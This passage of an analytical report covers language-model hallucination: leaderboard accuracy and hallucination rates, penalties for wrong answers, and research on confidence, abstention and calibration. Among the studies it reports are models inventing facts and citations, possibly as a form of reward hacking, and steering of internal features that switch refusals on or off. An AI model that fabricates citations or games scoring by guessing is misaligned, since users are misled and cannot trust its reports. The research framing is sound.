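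The next table shows four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the first two, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
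| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 42% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models tested, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate less than a third of GPT-5's, but its answers were no more reliable, since both models were right a little over 40% of the time when they answered. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered far fewer questions. Declining can still be useful because a declined question can go to a search engine or a larger model, and Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Haiku for this kind of work.

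Among models whose size is public, the larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest. Some small models also did better than many of their peers, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has 9 billion parameters.

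General capability was also a poor predictor of the net scores. Jackson and colleagues compared these scores with the company's Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of reasoning, programming, science and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on the index but had a low hallucination rate.

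Declining might be easier for a small model than for a large one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can decline any such question, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it can answer this particular one. A model that has learned more can rule out fewer questions, because it might be right on more of them. So even if a larger model estimates its chances better, it could still answer wrongly, instead of declining, on a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

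### The leaders in late 2026

Shortly after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place with an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to 40% of all questions and had a net score of 13 or 14, which agrees with the 13 reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That article describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be right, because a model that is correct on 54% of questions can't be wrong on 88% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The newer model answered more questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to the same share of the rest.

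In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

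At the start of November, a different model led on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures in the table are as published, except those marked with "about" or a limit, which are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22% |
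| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most about 48% | 4% | at most 46 | at most 4% |

For Fable 5.1, the gap between accuracy and net score is 22 points, so 22% of its responses were wrong. The other 32% of questions are the ones it did not get right, and 22/32 is about 69%. For Carbon, rearranging the same formula gives

$$a=\frac{\text{net}+h}{1+h}=\frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11}\approx 0.59.$$

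Argon isn't among the top three on net score, where the third-placed model has 46, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

The most accurate model therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but gave about a fifth as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

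Which model is better depends on how heavily a mistake is penalized. The scores below are based on the penalties from the start of this report and the assumption that neither model changes its behavior when the penalty changes.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 68 | 59 |
| 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| 3 points | 2 | 45 |
| 9 points | −130 | 18 |

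Carbon leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. Stating the penalty in the prompt might narrow the gap if Fable 5.1 can judge its own answers well, because it could then decline more of the questions it would probably get wrong.

Some of Fable's results come from a different Claude model, because Anthropic redirects requests that its safety filters flag. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that 9% of this test's questions were redirected from Fable 5, the previous version. That share is too small to explain a 58-point difference in hallucination rate. The ranking may have changed since, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 later in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first for general capability.

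Google's models did much better over the year, though the two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by about 5 points, while wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 5%. The hallucination rate is safer to compare across versions than accuracy is, because it doesn't count right answers. Removing a question that a model answers correctly therefore lowers its accuracy but not its hallucination rate. The new questions could have changed both measures, but neither moved by more than about 4 points for Fable 5.1, which took both versions. The fall in Google's hallucination rate from 88% to 11% must therefore come mostly from changes in the models, not the test.

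Highly accurate models differ in how often they decline. Carbon is more accurate than nearly every model from 2025 and declines far more readily than most of them. Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.1 are also highly accurate but don't decline often.

### Why a better model can have a worse hallucination rate

People often read the hallucination rate as a measure of how badly a model misjudges its own knowledge. It can mislead in both directions.

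MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, giving wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it didn't get right. It is a tiny model, with about a billion parameters, and can't have known many of the answers, so it must have declined almost every question. A program that always answers "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

Suppose a model estimates its probability of being right perfectly and answers whenever that probability is above 50%. Out of 100 questions, it has a 95% chance of being right on 60, a 60% chance on 20 and a 5% chance on the last 20. It declines the last 20 and answers the other 80, getting 69 right and 11 wrong on average. Its hallucination rate is 35%, because it answers 11 of the 31 questions it doesn't get right, and its net score is 69 − 11 = 58.

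Suppose that further training raises the model's chance of answering each of the last 20 questions correctly from 5% to 60%. Answering every question is now the best policy, so the model does, and it gets 81 right and 19 wrong. Its net score rises to 62, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% because it no longer declines anything. That is the worst possible score on this measure, even though the model is more accurate than before, estimates its chances just as well and follows the same rule.

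Real models have shown a milder version of this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original questions. Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy (67.2%, up from 65.4%) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%). By the formula, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, and Fable 5 to 22.0%. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change.

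If the two models knew the same facts and Fable 5.1 was just more willing to answer, it got about half of the extra questions right. A wrong answer loses one point in the net score, so answering those questions would score about the same as declining them. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate would then reflect more willingness to guess on close calls rather than worse self-knowledge. Anthropic describes the same change in Mythos 5.1. Fable is the public version of the Mythos models, with added safeguards. On factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

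Fable 5.1, the most accurate model then available, declined at most about 22% of the questions it would have got wrong. It declined 6.6% of the original questions and answered 23.8% incorrectly. The 22% figure assumes that it would have missed every question it declined, which would bring its potential mistakes to 30.4% of the questions.

The model may still have had good information about which answers were doubtful, but a low threshold for answering. The hypothetical Model D, for example, had useful confidence estimates but answered every question.

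### Forcing an answer

A model with a low hallucination rate may achieve it partly by declining questions that it could have answered correctly. The published scores can't show whether this is so, because they record only that the model declined.

Suppose two models each answer 70 questions out of 100, get 60 right and 10 wrong, and decline 30. They have the same accuracy, hallucination rate, net score and selective accuracy. If someone then makes both models answer the 30 declined questions, the first gets 3 right and 27 wrong, and the second gets 24 right and 6 wrong. Declining those questions improved the first model's net score, but the second would have had a much better net score if it had answered everything.

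The test has two rounds. In the first, the model may decline. In the second, it has to give its best guess on each question that it declined. If D is the share of questions it declined and r is its accuracy when forced to answer them, then declining cost it Dr right answers and avoided D(1 − r) wrong ones. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the refusals gained it

$$D\left[(1-r)\,\frac{t}{1-t}-r\right]$$

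points. This is positive when r is less than t. For the net score, where t is 0.5, the refusals helped if the model would have got fewer than half of those questions right.

A model that declined at random would be as accurate on the questions it declined as on the ones it answered. The further r falls below selective accuracy, the better the model was at choosing what to decline. In the example above, both models had a selective accuracy of 86%, but the first had an r of 10% and the second an r of 80%, so the second model's refusals were hardly better than random.

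SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have no second round. Among the studies of leading models described so far, the experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes closest. It compared two answers to each question, so it could count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones removed. But the researchers' rule made the models decline, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models choose for themselves when to decline.

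The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon narrow the possibilities. About 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 37%. The table treats all of that 37% as declined and shows what different values of r would mean per 100 questions.

| Accuracy if forced (r) | Accuracy if it answered everything | Right answers given up | Wrong answers avoided | Share of potential mistakes declined |
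| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 59% | 0 | 37 | 89% |
| 25% | 68% | 9 | 28 | 86% |
| 50% | 77% | 18 | 18 | 80% |
| 93% (declining at random) | 93% | 34 | 3 | 37% |

Most of the questions Carbon declined were very probably ones it would have got wrong. If it had declined at random, it would be able to answer 93% of all the questions correctly, which is hard to believe when the best accuracy on the leaderboard is 68%. If it could answer about as many correctly as Fable 5.1 did, declining prevented 28 wrong answers and lost 9 right ones. Declining would have lowered its net score only if it could get more than 77% right by answering everything. In every row but the last, it declined at least 80% of the questions it would have got wrong.

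The same reasoning suggests that Argon declined too many questions for this test. If it could have answered as many correctly as Carbon, another model from the same company, then matching Carbon's results would have meant answering at least 13 more questions in every 100, about 10 of them correctly and 2 or 3 incorrectly. Argon would therefore have been declining questions on which it had roughly an 80% chance of being right. That would make sense if the penalty for a wrong answer were 4 points or more, but with a penalty of 1 point it lowers the score. If Argon could have answered far fewer questions correctly than Carbon, however, its refusals may have been reasonable. Only a test that required an answer to every question could show which was the case.

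In such a test, a model may refuse again, or it may guess carelessly because it has already said that it doesn't know. Refusals also vary in how much they reveal. In one example that Jackson and colleagues give their grading model, the question is who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. The response says that it isn't aware of the answer but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, although Ginet is correct and a model that gave this response would have had a fair chance of being right if forced to choose.

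### Questions that nobody can answer

A model can't lose a correct answer by declining a question that nobody knows the answer to. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), includes such questions among its 20 datasets and tested 20 models on them. Larger models were little better at declining than smaller ones.

Recognizing that a question has no known answer is a different ability from the one AA-Omniscience measures. A model can do it from the question alone, and the right response is the same for every model. But a model needs information about its own knowledge to recognize that it doesn't know, for example, the heating value of coal coke. A model could therefore be excellent at recognizing unanswerable questions and still invent a figure for coal coke.

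The study found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. They got worse even in mathematics and science, which this training concentrates on. This may seem surprising, because a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to notice that information is missing.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had reported some evidence for that more hopeful view. The early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer. The two findings can both be true, because SimpleQA's questions do have known answers, and because a model can decline more often without declining the questions it would get wrong.

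Reasoning before answering is unlikely to consistently make models decline more or fewer questions. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before they answer, come from the same company, and have nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but o4-mini declined 1% of the questions while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

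## Why do models guess when their own confidence is low?

A model may give a wrong answer because its confidence does not indicate whether it is right, like the hypothetical Model A, or because it answers despite low confidence, like Model D. Making a model answer the questions it declined would separate these cases, and Kalai and colleagues came close to doing this in their *Nature* article. They ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models, first with the usual prompt and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because wrong answers carried no penalty.

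| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, prompt to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI had earlier listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 9% of those right. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered without that instruction. If the instruction didn't change its other answers, GPT-5-mini had a useful signal of which questions it would get wrong and used it to decide when to answer. o4-mini could answer about as many questions correctly but almost never declined to answer, so its results don't show whether it had such a signal.

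According to Kalai and colleagues, models guess because training on text leads them to make up facts, and later training fails to stop this because the scores developers care about reward guessing.

### Why predicting text produces made-up facts

Some errors come from false statements in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make up facts even if all of that text were true. Their proof compares generating a statement with judging whether one is valid.

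In the judging task, half of the statements come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors then has a lower limit:

$$\text{err}_{\text{generate}}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

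|V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, compares the model with its training text. It is the gap between how often each produces statements above the probability cutoff. Training should already have made δ small, for much the same reason as in the "no easy wins" assumption of Nakkiran and colleagues.

The 2 arises because errors make up half of the judging task, so each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model mistakes an error for a valid statement only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the task. Rejecting valid statements also leads to errors, because the probability not given to them must go to other plausible statements, most of which are false.

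A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model can't judge a birthday it has never seen. To estimate how common such facts are, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate. If the training text states N facts of some kind, and S of them appear exactly once, then

$$\text{sr}=\frac{S}{N}.$$

For a model trained just to predict text, the error rate on arbitrary facts is provably at least about sr, the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact limit is slightly lower because it subtracts δ, a second term that shrinks as the training data grows, and a third that is about half a percentage point for birthdays.

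The proof uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the "missing mass", which is the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues describe this estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing, in their supplement. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, then about a fifth of future questions, drawn in the same way, will concern a birthday that the text never mentioned. The singletons therefore aren't necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong.

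The model could still say "I don't know" about those people, and the theorem allows the training text to contain such replies. But a text predictor copies how often people write each continuation, and people who write "she was born on" nearly always continue with a date. A model that gave "I don't know" replies more often than they appear in its training text would have a larger δ.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that a good assistant should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its text should not match the training text in this respect. Its confidence can still match its accuracy. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

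The singleton rate doesn't explain every made-up fact. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on personal pages and in reference lists, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles.

### Why later training might not remove the guesses

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Even a model that knew its exact chance of being right on every question would get its highest score by answering all of them.

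They then examined ten prominent tests from four leaderboards as of mid-2025. These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In that test, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply containing made-up facts could get 5 or 6.

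Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh these incentives. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question of the main tests, an approach they call an "open rubric". Running the same questions with several penalties would measure how well a model adjusts its guessing to the penalty.

In February 2026 they tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. They ran each model alone and with the consistency check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows points per 100 questions, with the model alone before each arrow and with the check after it.

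| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, prompt to guess | Net score, usual prompt | Net score, prompt states penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models with the usual prompt, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every score with open rubrics. The gain in the "prompt to guess" column is somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers changed the check for that column to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

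The models' scores without the check are better evidence of self-knowledge. Stating a penalty of 1 point raised every net score, with gains ranging from 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 20 for Grok 4. The models therefore had some information about their likely mistakes that they hadn't been using. Claude Opus 4.5 was already using some of it. With the usual prompt, it declined about a third of the questions, and instructing it to guess raised its accuracy by only 9 points.

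But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. Poor incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also too sure of their answers.

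### Do test scores really cause the guessing?

Ordinary scoring mathematically rewards guessing, but this doesn't prove that leaderboards made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores. This is plausible, but they don't test it. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini faced the same leaderboards but declined to answer at very different rates, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive.

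Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the related idea that training rewards models for answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate much more in post-trained models than in base models.

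Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where making up a citation was most tempting. It was not, either in the original twelve model versions or after three more were added. With all fifteen versions, the test had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so the failed prediction counts against the idea without refuting it. The other results could also come from obedience, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

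*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier runs that trained three small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, under two different rewards. One version of each model got 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. The other lost points for wrong answers. On new questions scored with a penalty for wrong answers, the version trained with the penalty did better for all three models on both sets of questions. This is unsurprising, because that version had trained on the scoring rule used in the test. Still, it is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers produces guessing that loses points under a penalty. Nobody has run a controlled test of whether public leaderboards lead companies to choose such rewards.

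Another objection is that users may not want more refusals. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Xing also argues that checking confidence takes more computation, and that users prefer quick, confident answers, which also cost less to produce.

The point about cost is fair, since the consistency check runs a model three times for each question. The support for the 30% figure is much weaker. The 20% singleton rate in the analysis of rare training facts, from which the figure supposedly follows, is only an illustration, and most users' questions aren't about obscure birthdays. Open rubrics don't require frequent refusals either, because a test can set the penalty at zero. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how bad a mistake would be, so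 a model that has learned to follow stated penalties would still have to guess the stakes in an ordinary conversation. It could also label a doubtful answer as a guess, which their scoring of answers as right, wrong or declined doesn't cover.

### Does confidence drive the decision to decline?

Better incentives can help only if models can use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The models had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first.

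In the first phase, the model could not decline to answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the token probability of each chosen answer, corrected by temperature scaling. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined 56.6%. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it declined. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. The researchers also tried to predict which questions it declined from their difficulty, their wording and topic, and how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these.

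Confidence was the best predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained, and the refusals weren't well chosen. GPT-4o was right on 69% of the questions it answered. It would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right, judging by its accuracy in the first phase. By declining, it lost about 34 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 23 wrong ones.

The models' choices are partly due to the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". But GPT-4o's choices also seem to have followed its confidence only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for that confidence, which should allow much better choices than these. The figure warrants some caution, because they report two very different AUROCs for Gemma's confidence, 0.81 and 0.62.

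In the third phase, the researchers changed the confidence itself. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this activity in Gemma over 25 questions where its best answer had a much higher probability than the option to decline, and separately over 25 where the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that the researchers could add to or subtract from Gemma's activity on new questions.

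Without this intervention, Gemma declined about 28% of the 500 test questions. Pushing its activity toward low confidence raised the figure to 66.5%, and pushing it toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that an internal state related to confidence controls refusals rather than merely accompanying them. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were right about half the time, so Gemma, too, had been poor at picking which questions to decline.

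Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability away from declining and toward the answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned its confidence into a decision. I give this split less weight than the main result because they built the direction from the gap between the best answer and the option to decline, then measured the shift with nearly the same gap. That gap largely determines which option the model picks, so it was bound to explain much of the effect. A direction that represented only "answer rather than decline" might have produced similar numbers.

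In the last phase, the researchers prompted the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases with the help of another model and chose the one that made Gemma decline most reliably at the 100% threshold. A model that can act on its confidence may still need a suitably worded prompt to do so.

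Stated confidence also helped to predict refusals in all four models, beyond what token probabilities predicted, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's decision to decline can therefore depend partly on the less reliable signal. These results don't cover models that reason before answering, as the leading models of 2026 do.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

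In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more specific way the signal can fail. They traced the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers a question about a person. To do this, they studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas.

A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. Features that respond to well-known people and things switched this group off. The name Michael Jordan suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model replied "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin didn't suppress them, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on the features for well-known people and things anyway, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

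This mechanism responds to whether the model recognizes the name, not whether it knows the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar people, which reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

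The default refusal seems to come from post-training. When the researchers ran the same model as a plain text predictor, without the chat format, it completed a sentence about Michael Batkin with the claim that he plays pickleball. Kalai and colleagues expect training on text to produce this kind of guess.

The evidence comes from a few examples in one old model, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. But the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model and confirmed their role by intervening on them. If larger models work similarly, they would be most likely to guess wrongly when asked for obscure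 facts about famous subjects.

### Training a model to decline, or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of improving refusals in Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model by reinforcement learning, with points for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. The second left the model unchanged and added a separate step that decides whether to show the model's answer.

The simplest version of that step is a filter based on P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. The researchers recalibrated this estimate on 500 trivia questions and showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. They also trained a "selector", a modified copy of the model, to predict whether an answer is right, using four of the model's answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural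 Questions, which they had not used for training or recalibration.

In their scoring, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and a refusal scores 0. This is the scoring rule from the start of the report multiplied by 1 − t, so the best policy is the same. The table averages the scores and coverage over the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Wrong, of answers | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Wrong, of answers |
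| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold in the prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Recalibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

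On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against the filter's 0.779. Using the same training data only to readjust the original P(True) scores worked no better than the filter, so the selector had learned something about which answers were right that P(True) didn't reflect.

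Reinforcement learning made the model decline far more often than the prompt alone did, but its best version scored barely better than declining everything. The researchers tried four variants, and the differences between them changed from one training run to the next. They point to one possible difficulty. The training compares the reward for each response with the average reward for the other responses to the same question. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every response in the group is an answer, then

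$$(c_i-t)-\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}(c_j-t)=c_i-\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}(c_j),$$

and the penalty t disappears. A model that never happens to decline a question gets no direct signal from the penalty that it should have.

Only part of the selector's advantage carried over to Natural Questions. It still ranked answers better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, and a smaller share of the answers it let through were wrong. But its probabilities were too high. Only 54% of the answers it let through at the 65% threshold counted as right, and only 66% at the 85% threshold, so declining everything would have scored better.

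Strict grading made this result look somewhat worse than it was. Human reviewers checked some of the answers and found correct ones that the automatic grader had rejected for their wording. Correcting those grades raised the selector's average score on Natural Questions from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the true score is positive or negative. The advantage on TriviaQA remained after the review.

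### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, propose a simpler change than rewriting the tests, which is to publish a calibration score with every benchmark result. For tests with clear right answers, this requires only a confidence value for each answer. They want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023. They see their proposal as compatible with penalties for wrong answers.

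Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, even though every answer it gives is false. A calibration score measures only whether the model's confidence is accurate, so it doesn't replace an open rubric, which measures whether the model acts on that confidence.

A calibration score also needs to be reported with a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, because Model A would look perfect on calibration alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice because it ignores whether confidence numbers match actual accuracy. The selector's results on Natural Questions partly support this view, since good ranking wasn't enough there to make a fixed threshold work. But its results on TriviaQA came from better ranking, which a calibration score alone could have missed.

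Publishing calibration error may not be enough to change how developers train their models. Humanity's Last Exam already lists it beside accuracy, and the model at the top of its leaderboard is still poorly calibrated.

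## Is self-knowledge a separate ability once accuracy is accounted for?

A model with a higher AUROC better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but it may not be any better at judging itself, because a more accurate model also has more information to use when it judges its answers. Suppose two people read letters off an eye chart and say how sure they are of each one. The person with sharp eyesight sees most letters clearly and makes mistakes only on the few that look blurred, so the doubtful answers are easy to pick out. Nearly every letter looks blurred to the person with poor eyesight, so right guesses feel much like wrong ones. The first person will have the higher AUROC even if both use what they see equally well.

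Part of any difference in AUROC between two models may therefore come from a difference in accuracy. To measure the rest, researchers have to compare each model's confidence with the best confidence that its evidence allows.

### Putting answers and confidence on one scale

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate self-knowledge from accuracy. Suppose someone reads sentences and has to decide whether each one is missing the word "the". The theory assumes that every sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for a missing word. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for complete sentences and one with a higher average for sentences with a missing word. The person answers "missing" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

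The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). It measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H, which is how often the person says "missing" when a word is missing, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often the person says so when nothing is:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 2. So does someone with 93% hits and 31% false alarms, who is just quicker to say "missing". The position of the cutoff captures that tendency:

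$$c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

It is 0 for the first person and −0.5 for the second.

An ideal judge would base confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff. For a judge with no bias toward either answer, the theory gives these values:

| d' | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three judges use their evidence perfectly, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from how well they answer.

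The remedy is to work backward from the confidence ratings. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed ratings. It is in the same units as d', so dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

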